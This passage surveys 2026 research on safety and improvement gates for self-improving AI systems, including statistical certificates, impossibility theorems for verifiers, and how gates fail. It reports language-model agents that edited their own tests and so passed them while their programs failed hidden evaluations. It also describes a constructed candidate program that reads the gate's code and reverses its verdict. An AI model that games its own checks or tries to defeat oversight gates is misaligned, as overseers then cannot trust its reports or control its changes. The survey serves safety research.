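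Wu and colleagues also ran a real training loop that taught a small network to classify images from ImageNet-100. In each round, the machine continued training three copies at different learning rates, chose the best, and compared it with the incumbent on 25,000 random draws. Only the first candidate was right on 3,941 draws, and only the incumbent was right on 954, so the machine adopted the candidate. Accuracy on separate images rose from 65.4% to 77.4%. The second candidate had scored 0.4 points higher than the incumbent during development, but in the comparison only the candidate was right on 401 draws and only the incumbent on 405, so the machine rejected it. A single test at the 5% level would have made the same two decisions. The run shows that the procedure works from start to finish, but two attempts are too few to test the error budget.

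The revision also corrects earlier results. The 2025 version reported a certified gain of 5.5 percentage points on the image benchmark CIFAR-100. That figure used a different baseline, and matched runs give 1.5 points. Wu and colleagues no longer count the improvements they reported on CIFAR-10 and a lunar-landing game as certified, because the published bounds don't support them.

### SEA: small changes around a frozen model

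*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) adapts SGM's gate for SEA, an agent that fixes software bugs. SEA's language model stays fixed, and the agent can change only a small adapter and the harness. The adapter sets how often the agent uses each of several short strategy instructions, such as "explore broadly". The harness contains the agent's prompts, tools, memory and step limits. Each edit to the harness creates a new version, so an auditor can later tell which version was running.

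To test a harness edit, the gate runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and calculates a lower confidence bound on the gain. It then subtracts a correction because the edited agent may create situations that differ from those in the test. It accepts the edit if the result is no lower than a small negative tolerance, so a valid certificate may show only that the new version isn't much worse.

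The confidence bound is "anytime-valid", which means it holds at all sample sizes simultaneously. An ordinary bound holds only for a sample size chosen in advance, so an agent that checked it after every task and stopped at a favourable moment would exceed the stated error rate.

SEA has no fixed lifetime, so its budget must cover any number of tests. The kth test gets δ / (3.39 × k × ln²(k + 1)), where the constant 3.39 makes the levels add up to δ. For δ = 0.05, the table compares these levels with halving and with the levels in SGM's revised experiments, δ / (k(k + 1)).

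| Test | Halving | SGM | SEA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 0.025 | 0.025 | 0.031 |
| 2nd | 0.0125 | 0.0083 | 0.0061 |
| 10th | 0.000049 | 0.00045 | 0.00026 |
| 100th | 4 × 10⁻³² | 0.0000050 | 0.0000069 |

Halving leaves almost nothing for later tests, while the other two schedules remain usable for much longer.

Sengupta takes all the statistical tools from published work but doesn't prove that they remain valid together when an agent generates its own data. The correction also depends on how strongly an edit changes the agent's situation, and the designer has to supply that number.

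The experiments are little evidence about the gate. On 52 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, SEA with GPT-5.5 solved 34, compared with 29 when its algorithms were off. With GLM 5.2 it solved 28, compared with 24. But Sengupta switched off the gate for harness edits in the full system, because a round with it took about 90 minutes and everything else took about 7. When the gate ran alone, it accepted no edits, and the unchanged agent solved 36 problems. Essentially the same agent therefore solved 29 problems in one run and 36 in another, a larger difference than the five problems credited to the algorithms.

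### Allowing some errors, and testing in batches

A gate designed to avoid even one bad change will reject many good ones. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) therefore limits the expected share of bad changes among those accepted, counting the share as zero if the agent accepts nothing. A change is bad if it lowers performance by at least a stated amount. The gate can use more lenient levels after each acceptance, since one error among twenty accepted changes is a smaller share than one among two.

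The TRUST gate also reuses test examples. A candidate designed with knowledge of past results may do unusually well on old examples, so TRUST requires stronger evidence when an example may be a repeat. The guarantee holds only if this correction is large enough. In tests with two language models on three benchmarks, an average of 2.78% of the changes TRUST accepted were inferior, compared with 45.59% under a rule that accepts any higher score. TRUST also achieved higher final scores than the stricter statistical gates. It suits changes that developers can undo, but when a change is irreversible, a single mistake may matter more than the average share of inferior changes.

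*Pay Once, Certify Every Round* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reduces the amount of testing needed by judging a whole batch of candidates against one set of scores for the incumbent. Its gate can also certify that no candidate in the batch meets the required improvement, whereas a rejection by SGM may only mean that the evidence was too weak. In six recorded runs of a model rewriting its own prompt, the gate used 19.4% of the possible scores on average and gave no wrong verdicts. The guarantee covers a fixed list of tasks, with one recorded score for each program on each task.

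### The limit on classifier gates

Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, argues that a gate can't keep risk low forever and still be useful if it classifies each proposed change as safe or unsafe by measuring some of the change's features. The features of safe and unsafe changes overlap, so any range of values that sometimes occurs among safe changes also sometimes occurs among unsafe ones.

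Let δₙ be the probability that the gate accepts an unsafe change at step n, and TPRₙ the probability that it accepts a safe one. (TPR stands for "true positive rate".) Scrivens wants the sum of all the δₙ to be finite, which limits total risk, and the sum of all the TPRₙ to be infinite, so that the gate never stops accepting safe changes. The two probabilities are linked by

TPRₙ ≤ C × δₙ^β, where β = (a − 1)/a for some a > 1.

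To derive this, let R be how many times more likely a set of feature values is among safe changes than among unsafe ones. TPRₙ is the average, over unsafe changes, of R where the gate accepts and 0 where it rejects. Hölder's inequality bounds this average by the product of C and δₙ^β, where C is the 1/a power of the average of R^a over unsafe changes.

For example, suppose a single feature follows a bell curve for each kind of change, and the curves are one standard deviation apart. Taking a = 3 gives β = 2/3 and C ≈ 2.72. If δₙ is 0.01/n², the TPRₙ add up to less than 0.46, so even if every proposal were safe, the gate would on average only ever accept less than one change.

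The same happens whenever δₙ shrinks at least as fast as 1/n^p for some p above 1, provided C is finite for a large enough a. It need not happen if δₙ shrinks like 1/(n ln² n), as SEA's levels do. Scrivens therefore adds a bound that holds for any finite number of steps. With the same bell curves, a million steps and a budget of one expected unsafe acceptance, the best classifier accepts at most about 87 safe changes if all the proposals are safe. A verifier that never accepts an unsafe change and accepts half of the safe ones would accept 500,000.

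Wu and colleagues prove a related result for SGM. If the evidence from each test is limited in a certain way, the machine will almost surely eventually stop accepting changes. But for tests with up to 512 win-or-lose comparisons, their bound on the expected number of acceptances is 2⁵¹² × δ, which is too large to be useful in practice.

Both limits assume that the evidence about each candidate stays bounded. A gate can avoid them by running more comparisons as its level α shrinks. By Hoeffding's inequality, the number of comparisons only has to grow in proportion to ln(1/α). If improvements above some fixed size keep appearing and fresh data doesn't run out, a fallible statistical test can keep total risk finite and still accept improvements forever.

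### What the verifier's escape assumes

Scrivens's own solution is a sound verifier that accepts only changes close to a version known to be safe. Suppose a robot's controller has parameters θ₀ and keeps at least a distance m from every obstacle in a list of test scenarios. Suppose also that changing the parameters by a distance d moves the robot's path by at most L × d. The verifier accepts new parameters θ if

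distance(θ, θ₀) < m / L.

The path then moves by less than m, so the robot can't hit anything in those scenarios.

The argument is valid, but its conclusion depends on a safe starting point, a fixed list of scenarios and a correct L. *Empirical Validation of the Classification-Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (2026), a companion paper, estimates L for a controller with 240 parameters by trying 300 changes and multiplying the largest effect by 2.5. With m = 0.326 and L = 44.57, the permitted distance is 0.0073. All 200 random changes within that distance were safe, but the verifier could still be unsound if there is a steeper direction that the trials missed.

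Scrivens also tested the method on GPT-2, an early language model, again estimating L by experiment. "Safe" meant that the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, stayed below twice its starting value. All 50 changes inside the permitted region passed, as did 92 of 100 outside it. Fifty successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 6%, so this is statistical evidence much like SGM's. For systems with up to 17,408 parameters, Scrivens calculated L instead of estimating it. For a model with the dimensions of Qwen-7B, the calculated bound allows only about two training steps.

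The verifier is itself a simple classifier whose feature is the distance from θ₀. The theorem doesn't apply to it because, if L is correct, every unsafe change is at least m/L from θ₀, so the overlap assumption fails for this feature. Whether the theorem applies to a gate therefore depends on what the gate measures, not on whether it is called a verifier.

The "unlimited benefit" in Scrivens counts the safe changes that the gate accepts, whether or not they improve anything. All of these changes stay within a small region around the original version. To move further, the developers have to establish that a new starting point is safe.

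### Agents that write their own tests

SGM's guarantee requires that the agent cannot change the test. In *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*, Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied language models that could edit their own tests. The models wrote programs to play five Atari games and improved them over ten rounds. In each round, a model could edit both the program and the tests that scored it. The researchers also ran the programs in a hidden evaluation that changed the game slightly, for example by sometimes repeating the previous action.

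The verifier–deployment gap is the difference between a program's score on the model's own tests and its score in the hidden evaluation. Seven models each produced a final program for each of five games. All 35 programs scored at least 0.70 out of 1 on the models' own tests, but 15 did worse than random play in the hidden evaluation. GPT-5.5's programs scored 1.00 on its own tests in every game, but in the hidden evaluation they got the lowest possible score in Pong and no points in Seaquest.

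Some agents never found a good strategy, and others overwrote a good one after finding it. In one Breakout run, DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 17.6 points, fell to 7.5, recovered to 18.1 and finished at 12.2, while nearly all of its own tests passed throughout.

Guo and colleagues conclude that weaker models tend to damage strategies they have already found, while stronger ones are more stable but still misjudge how their programs will perform in the hidden evaluation. Their figures only partly support this. In Breakout runs with equal numbers of proposals, the final program scored on average 9.5 points below the best one for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 points below for MiniMax-M2.7. MiniMax's programs never became good, so their scores had little room to fall. As a share of the best score, the losses were similar, at 56% and 64%.

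Their remedy, SEAL, lets the agent keep its own tests but adds a hidden audit that compares each new program with the current one. If the new program is clearly worse, SEAL restores the old program and its tests. The agent learns only whether SEAL accepted the change. In the main Breakout experiment, SEAL raised the average final score for all six models tested, for example from 7.9 to 30.0 for Gemini-3-Flash. When the agents could see the audit's scores, the results were worse for five of the six. Each average came from three runs, and some varied widely.

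The comparison with equal numbers of proposals separates the effect of the audit from that of restoring old versions. The average final score across four models was 7.7 without protection and 15.4 with SEAL. A gate that restored old versions based on the agent's own tests reached 13.9. In this small experiment, most of the benefit came from refusing to overwrite the current program, even though the agent had written the tests behind each refusal.

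These results show that a high score on an agent's own tests can be nearly worthless as a certificate, but the agent's control over the tests may not have been the only cause. The agents didn't know how the hidden evaluation changed the game, so an honest outside tester with the same information might also have written unrepresentative tests. The results also don't extend to internal verifiers that the system can't change, such as Peano arithmetic's proof checker.

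Guo and colleagues also prove a limit on any gate that relies only on what the agent can see. Let d be the largest difference between the probabilities of any visible result for harmful and harmless changes. Then

false-acceptance rate + false-rejection rate ≥ 1 − d.

If d is 0.1, at least one of the two error rates must be 45% or more. The same inequality applies to an outside gate, with d measured on the evidence available to that gate. An outside audit therefore helps only if its evidence separates good changes from bad ones better than the agent's does. SEAL once accepted a program whose audit score had risen from 12.7 to 14.2 while its hidden evaluation score had fallen from 17.6 to 13.8.

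An outside judge may also miss the fault it is supposed to detect. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) describes a language model that helped decide whether updates to another model could go ahead. Its scores hardly changed as the material it judged became more unbalanced, although the scores of two larger models given the same inputs did change. The problem went away in all 16 settings tested when the judge was told to give a score of at most 0.10 if more than half of the material came from one source.

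## 2026: what no terminating verifier can decide about a successor

A statistical gate can misjudge a successor because it tests only a sample of what the successor does. A more powerful gate could read the successor's entire code and analyse it for any finite time before deciding. In October 2026, Moser and colleagues proved that even a gate like this must sometimes accept a change that isn't an improvement or reject one that is.

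Here, each agent is a program, which can be any combination of model weights and code that a computer can run. The gate V(p, q) always halts. It is sound if it accepts only successors q with a higher true score J than the current program p, and complete if it accepts every such successor.

Their main example uses a very simple score:

J(p) = 1 if p eventually outputs 1 on input 0, and J(p) = 0 otherwise.

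A program that outputs anything else or runs forever scores 0, so q improves on p exactly when q outputs 1 and p doesn't.

### Rice's theorem and Kleene's recursion theorem

A property of programs is semantic if it depends only on what a program does, not on how its code does it. "Outputs 1 on input 0" is semantic, while "has fewer than 100 lines" is not. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation, is that no program can decide a semantic property correctly for every program, unless all programs have the property or none do.

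The proof relies on the halting problem. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program a and input i, whether a ever stops on i. Suppose a program D could decide whether any given program outputs 1 on input 0. To find out whether a stops on i, one could write a new program that runs a on i, discards the result and then outputs 1. The new program outputs 1 exactly if a stops on i, so applying D to it would solve the halting problem, which is impossible. The argument also works for other semantic properties, with a different behaviour in place of "outputs 1".

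If p always outputs 0, then "q is an improvement on p" is a semantic property of q. Rice's theorem therefore implies that no gate is both sound and complete, as Moser and colleagues acknowledge. Their proof goes further and constructs a specific candidate that defeats a given gate. It uses Stephen Kleene's 1938 recursion theorem, the analogue for programs of the diagonal lemma for sentences. For every computable rule f that turns programs into programs, some program e behaves exactly like f(e), so a program can use its own complete code as data.

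### A candidate that reverses the verdict

Let p be a program that always outputs 0, and let V be any gate. By the recursion theorem, there is a program q that does the following on input 0:

1. Compute V(p, q).
2. If V accepts q, output 0.
3. If V rejects q, output 1.

Since V always halts, q does too. If V accepts q, then q outputs 0 and is no better than p, so V is unsound. If V rejects q, then q outputs 1 and is an improvement, so V is incomplete.

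The output of q is fixed from the start and doesn't change after installation, but V can't predict it correctly because q runs V and reverses V's verdict.

The argument works for any score that depends only on a program's behaviour, such as expected reward or success rate on a benchmark, as long as some program scores higher than another. In step 2, q then behaves like the lower-scoring program, and in step 3 like the higher-scoring one.

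A gate can be sound by rejecting every candidate or complete by accepting every candidate, but no gate can be both. Every gate also makes infinitely many mistakes, because one that made only finitely many could be made perfect by adding a list of corrections. This doesn't determine what share of candidates a gate gets wrong.

### Search, chance and secrecy

A developer may need only a searcher that finds one improvement whenever the list of proposals contains one, rather than a verdict on every candidate. The searcher S receives p and the code of the program that generates the list. It must always halt, returning an improvement from the list if there is one and "none" otherwise.

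Moser and colleagues prove that this is impossible too. Suppose the list consists of a program q followed by endless copies of p. On input 0, q runs S on this list, then outputs 0 if S returns q and 1 otherwise. If S returns q, q is not an improvement. If S returns "none" or p, q is an improvement that S failed to return.

This proof depends on the requirement that S always halts. Since p scores 0, a searcher that need not halt could run all the proposals side by side and return the first one to output 1. On the list above, the searcher and q would wait for each other forever, so q would never output 1 and the searcher would not miss an improvement.

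Real gates often have features that the simple model leaves out, but most of them don't help:

- **Randomness.** Suppose a gate flips coins and gives the right verdict on every pair with probability at least 2/3. If it halts for every sequence of coin flips, a program can run through all the possibilities and calculate the exact probability of acceptance. A gate that accepted whenever this probability was at least 1/2 would be sound, complete and free of chance, which is impossible.
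- **Secrecy.** If the proposer doesn't know the gate's code, it can't deliberately construct q. The program q exists all the same, so the gate is still not sound and complete for every candidate. Over time, the proposer may also learn to predict the gate from its decisions.
- **Memory.** A gate may change its verdicts as it gains experience. In any particular state, it is an ordinary gate, and some candidate defeats it.

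The theorems don't cover a gate that includes consulting a person, because such a gate isn't a program that always halts. That doesn't show that people would judge every candidate correctly.

The statistical gates of the previous section don't contradict these results. They estimate scores from runs that finish, and they may reject real improvements.

### What a time limit restores

The impossibility disappears if the score has a time limit. Let J_T(p) be 1 if p outputs 1 on input 0 within T steps, and 0 otherwise. A gate can compute this bounded score by running p for T steps.

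Moser and colleagues describe a searcher that considers at most B proposals and limits the time for generating each one. It runs each proposal for up to T steps and returns the first with a higher bounded score than p. It always halts, returns only proposals that raise the bounded score, and finds such a proposal if one exists within its limits. The limits may vary with p and the list of proposals, as long as the searcher can compute them in advance.

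The same method works for agents that interact with an environment, under stricter conditions. The numbers of actions, observations and steps must be finite, and the agent's computing time at each step must be limited. The environment's probabilities and rewards must be fractions that a program can calculate exactly.

The self-referential candidate q now fails because it runs out of time. Before producing any output, q has to run the searcher, which has to run q. So q can finish only after a simulated copy of q has finished or reached the time limit. Either way, q can't produce an output within T steps. Its bounded score is therefore 0, and the searcher correctly doesn't return it.

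After T steps, the searcher inside q stops the simulation and returns "none", and q then outputs 1. The searcher therefore fails to find q, which is an improvement under the original score. The guarantee holds only for the bounded score.

### Drift: a rising score and a falling one

The difference between the two scores can grow with repeated updates. In a construction by Moser and colleagues, a program faces several tasks. The bounded score counts the tasks it solves within a time limit, and the true score counts all the tasks it ever solves.

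Suppose there are six tasks and the time limit is one hour. The original program, p₀, solves every task but takes slightly more than an hour on each. Each update makes the program solve one task almost instantly and give up on another.

| Program | Solved in time | Solved too late | Not solved | Bounded score | True score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| p₀ | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| p₁ | 1 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
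| p₂ | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| p₃ | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

A gate that is sound and complete for the bounded score accepts all three updates. The bounded score rises from 0 to 3 while the true score falls from 6 to 3. No program in the chain refers to the gate or is designed to deceive it.

The guarantee about the bounded score carries over from one round to the next, since that score rises every time. The true score already falls at the first update, and repetition makes the loss larger. Moser and colleagues' conclusion that the guarantee doesn't carry over is therefore not quite exact.

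A two-hour limit would reveal the decline. Moser and colleagues therefore recommend a short limit for routine decisions and occasional tests with a longer one. It is an open question how fast the true score could fall if the proposer adapted to the schedule of longer tests.

### Gates that demand a proof

Schmidhuber's Gödel machine accepts a rewrite only with a proof that it is useful. Such a gate checks a certificate along with the old and new programs, and it is sound if its proof system is sound. Moser and colleagues show that the gate still misses infinitely many improvements.

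With their simple score, a certificate has to establish that q outputs 1 and that p never does. The part about q is easy, since the certificate can state how many steps q takes and the gate can run q for that long. The part about p is difficult, because a sound proof system that could prove every true statement of the form "this program never outputs 1" would solve the halting problem. One could run a program while searching for a proof that it never stops, and one of the two would eventually succeed. So some true improvements have no certificate. There must be infinitely many, because if there were only finitely many, the designers could add them all to the gate as special cases.

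For example, suppose p searches for an even number above 2 that is not the sum of two primes, and outputs 1 if it finds one. Let q output 1 immediately. Then q improves on p exactly if no such number exists, which is Goldbach's conjecture. A certificate for this improvement would have to prove the conjecture.

If the designers already know that p scores 0, the number of steps that q takes is a complete certificate. Every improvement on p then has a certificate that the gate can check, even though without a certificate no gate can decide whether q is an improvement. The self-referential candidate doesn't defeat such a gate, because q can't compute in finite time that it has no certificate.

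### Which properties have finite certificates

Some requirements are harder to certify than "outputs 1". *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) considers a gatekeeper that must decide from a program's code whether it may run. A property is confirmable if some verifier accepts at least one certificate for each program that has the property and none for any program that lacks it. Certificates may be of any finite length, and finding them may take any amount of time.

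Pérez-Acle applies this definition to three rules, in November 2026:

| Rule | Are violations confirmable? | Is compliance confirmable? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Never perform a forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output whichever of two secrets the program receives | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |

One can certify that a program breaks the first rule by giving the number of steps after which it performs the forbidden operation. No similar method can certify every program that complies. A program might run some other computation and perform the forbidden operation only if that computation stops. This program is safe exactly when the computation runs forever, so a way to certify every safe program would solve the halting problem.

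For the rule about secrets, the verifier may be unable to tell a program that has stopped publishing from one that is slow. Suppose a program publishes 0 at once when it receives one secret, but runs a long computation before publishing 0 when it receives the other. The outputs differ only if the computation never ends, and no finite run can establish that. A finite run can't confirm compliance either, because outputs that have matched so far may differ later. Pérez-Acle's rule ignores differences in timing, so a stricter definition of secrecy could give different results.

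Similarly, a program that has not yet answered a request may still answer it, and one that has answered a thousand requests may fail to answer the next.

Pérez-Acle proves a criterion for properties that depend only on a program's visible actions and answers. Such a property is confirmable exactly when a machine can list finite records of behaviour such that a program has the property if and only if it matches a record on the list. "Performs the forbidden operation" meets this criterion because one occurrence is enough to confirm it. "Never performs it" fails because the next action could break the rule. "Answers every request" fails because a finite record covers only finitely many requests.

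Because of this criterion, Pérez-Acle recommends rules that a program can satisfy by visibly doing something, such as publishing a signed statement before it acts. Compliance with such a rule can be confirmed, but the rule may not provide the protection its designers want, because a program can publish the statement and then perform the forbidden operation.

### A safe program that the verifier can't certify

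For any sound verifier of safety, Pérez-Acle constructs a safe program for which the verifier accepts no certificate. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety, performs the forbidden operation if it finds one, and does nothing else. If the verifier accepted a certificate, the program would find it and perform the forbidden operation, so the verifier would be unsound. A sound verifier therefore accepts no certificate for the program, so the search never ends and the program is safe.

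This program consists of the verifier's code and a fixed set of extra instructions, so it is longer than the verifier by a roughly constant amount. Pérez-Acle built such programs for four simple verifiers, whose code was 64 to 409 characters long. The extra instructions took just under 950 characters each time. None of the verifiers certified its program, and none of the programs performed the forbidden operation in 100,000 steps.

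However, a gatekeeper may not need to certify all safe programs. If its designers specify which programs it must admit, it needs a set that contains all of those and no unsafe ones, and a way to check whether a program is in the set. For example, the designers might require it to admit every two-line program that loads a number and returns it. These programs are all safe, and the gatekeeper can recognise them from their code. Scrivens's verifier similarly accepts only parameter changes within a certain distance of a safe starting point.

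Existing software also makes compromises of this kind. The verifier for eBPF, a system for adding small programs to an operating system's kernel, admits only programs it can prove safe and rejects some safe ones.

### The cost of an exact check

A gatekeeper can decide whether a program breaks a rule within T steps by running it in isolation for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can get the answer faster for every program by analysing the code.

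The proof uses a program that runs the checker on its own code, with time limit T. If the verdict is "safe", the program performs the forbidden operation, and otherwise it does nothing. Any verdict that arrives well before the limit is therefore wrong. A checker that is always right must take so long that the program has no time left to act on the verdict. On an ordinary computer, the checker needs T steps, up to a constant factor.

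The program that forces this much work can be short. It needs only a fixed set of instructions and the number T, and a limit of a trillion steps takes just 40 bits to write down. Moser and colleagues' searcher checks each proposal by running it, and in the worst case no exact method can do much better.

Pérez-Acle tested eight checkers against programs of this kind, with limits from 8 to 1,024 steps. Only the checker that ran the program for the full time was ever right. One that ran it for half the time was wrong at every limit, as was one that searched the code for the forbidden operation.

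Real computers have finite memory, so a gatekeeper can in principle decide any of these questions about them. But a program with 100 bits of memory can pass through 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) different states before repeating one, so running it until it stops or repeats a state could take far too long.

### Random programs

These theorems prove that difficult programs exist, but not that they are common. To see how often a short test is wrong, Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million random programs, 200,000 at each even length from 4 to 24 instructions, and excluded from the analysis those whose true status couldn't be determined.

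Only 1.6% of the programs ever performed the forbidden operation. The test ran each program for a fixed number of steps and permitted it if it had not performed the forbidden operation by then. Among unsafe programs with 24 instructions, the test permitted 30.2% after 8 steps, 2.9% after 16 and 0.2% after 32. Across all program lengths, a test of 64 steps missed two unsafe programs, and tests of 128 steps or more missed none.

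For the rule about secrets, the test compared what a program had published under each of the two secrets when time ran out. From 64 steps upwards, it rejected between 0.03% and 0.37% of compliant programs, depending on their length, and more time didn't help. Pérez-Acle examined the programs that the longest tests had wrongly rejected. Each published the same endless sequence under both secrets but at different speeds, so one output was always longer when the test stopped. A test that ignored differences in length would accept these programs, but it would also accept programs that reveal a secret by stopping their output.

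The low error rates in the simulations apply to random programs, and an AI system's proposals aren't random. A system that has learned which changes pass a test may produce programs that fail only after the test ends, so the simulations don't estimate the error rate of a gate in use.

The impossibility theorems show that every gate fails on some candidate, but they don't show that a particular system will propose such a candidate or estimate how likely that is. Moser and colleagues stress that self-improvement can still occur and that useful gates are possible in restricted settings. Their self-referential candidate has to contain the gate's code or a very good prediction of its verdict, and an ordinary update is unlikely to contain either. The drift example seems more relevant as a warning for ordinary systems, because it needs only a time limit and a proposer that favours speed.

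### Certifying one's own generality

*The Relativity of AGI* (Majumdar, January 2026) applies Rice's theorem to artificial general intelligence (AGI). It defines AGI relative to a set of tasks, how often each occurs, a performance measure and a resource budget. Among other things, an agent has to do well on most tasks, learn new ones and transfer what it has learned. The same agent may meet the definition for one mixture of tasks but not another.

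Whether an agent meets the definition depends only on its behaviour. Majumdar concludes from Rice's theorem that no program can decide this correctly for every agent, and that an agent therefore can't run such a program on itself. According to the paper, self-improvement plans that depend on this kind of self-certification are ill-posed.

The result rules out a procedure that is right about all agents, but an agent may need one that is right only about itself and its successors. The result also doesn't exclude a sound procedure that sometimes fails to recognise generality.

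The use of Rice's theorem also needs more justification, because the theorem is about unrestricted programs and Majumdar's agents must stay within a budget. If the budget limits their computing time and there are finitely many tasks in simple enough environments, a gate can test an agent on all of them, as Moser and colleagues' searcher does. With infinitely many tasks, the question may still be undecidable, but that requires a separate proof.

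### Finding solutions faster, or accepting new ones

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, distinguishes two kinds of improvement in a successor. The successor may score higher because it is better at finding solutions that the old system's verifier would have accepted. It may also solve tasks for which the old system had no acceptable solution.

Lu tested the distinction with a program that repairs small logical formulas by changing their operators. Each formula combines four or eight inputs in pairs, using AND, OR or XOR ("one or the other but not both"). One version of the program tried the possible repairs in order. The other recorded the inputs on which earlier attempts had failed and skipped any repair that would also fail on them. In 36,864 paired runs, both versions always found a correct repair. When every operator in an eight-input formula could be changed,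 the first version called the verifier 1,094 times on average and the second about 10 times. Both could repair the formula to match any of the same 2,187 targets.

When the program was permitted to change only the operators that act directly on the inputs, it could reach just 81 of these targets. Suppose, for example, that there are four inputs, the last operator must remain AND, and the target is "(a and b) or (c and d)". When a and b are 1 and c and d are 0, the target's value is 1. But AND, OR and XOR all turn the two zeros into 0, so the final AND gives 0, and no search method can find a permitted repair.

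Lu proves that a successor can solve problems the old system never could only if what the rules permit or what the verifier accepts changes. A higher score alone doesn't show that either has changed. If either has, the developers need to check again that the verifier is sound.

### How these limits differ from Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem limits what a theory can prove about its own proofs, so it affects agents that must justify trust in their own reasoning. The gate theorem doesn't require the gate to prove anything about itself, and it also applies to outside verifiers, including those that use a much stronger theory than the successor does. A stronger theory would let a parent approve a successor that uses a weaker one, but a gate based on the stronger theory would still be a program, so some candidate would defeat it.

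Resource limits also affect the two results differently. Critch showed that a version of Löb's theorem holds for proofs of limited length, but the gate theorem no longer applies under a time limit. Even then, an exact check may take about as long as running the successor.

*Self-Reference in Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the two as separate obstacles: a system can't certify its own future reasoning, and it can't work out all the effects of a change to its code. The paper concludes that they limit recursive self-improvement "without precluding its existence". Its own proposal requires only approximate trust in a successor over a limited period.

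Pérez-Acle's safe program without a certificate shows both kinds of limit. Suppose the verifier accepts proofs in Peano arithmetic. The program searches for a proof that it is safe and performs the forbidden operation if it finds one. If such a proof existed, Peano arithmetic would also prove, by tracing the program's steps, that the program is unsafe, and so would be inconsistent. This argument can be formalized in Peano arithmetic, which therefore proves "if Peano arithmetic is consistent, the program is safe". If Peano arithmetic also proved its own consistency, it would prove that the program is safe, and so would be inconsistent. A consistent Peano arithmetic therefore can't prove its own consistency, which is Gödel's second theorem again. A stronger theory that proves Peano arithmetic consistent can certify this program, but the same construction gives another safe program that the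 stronger theory can't certify.
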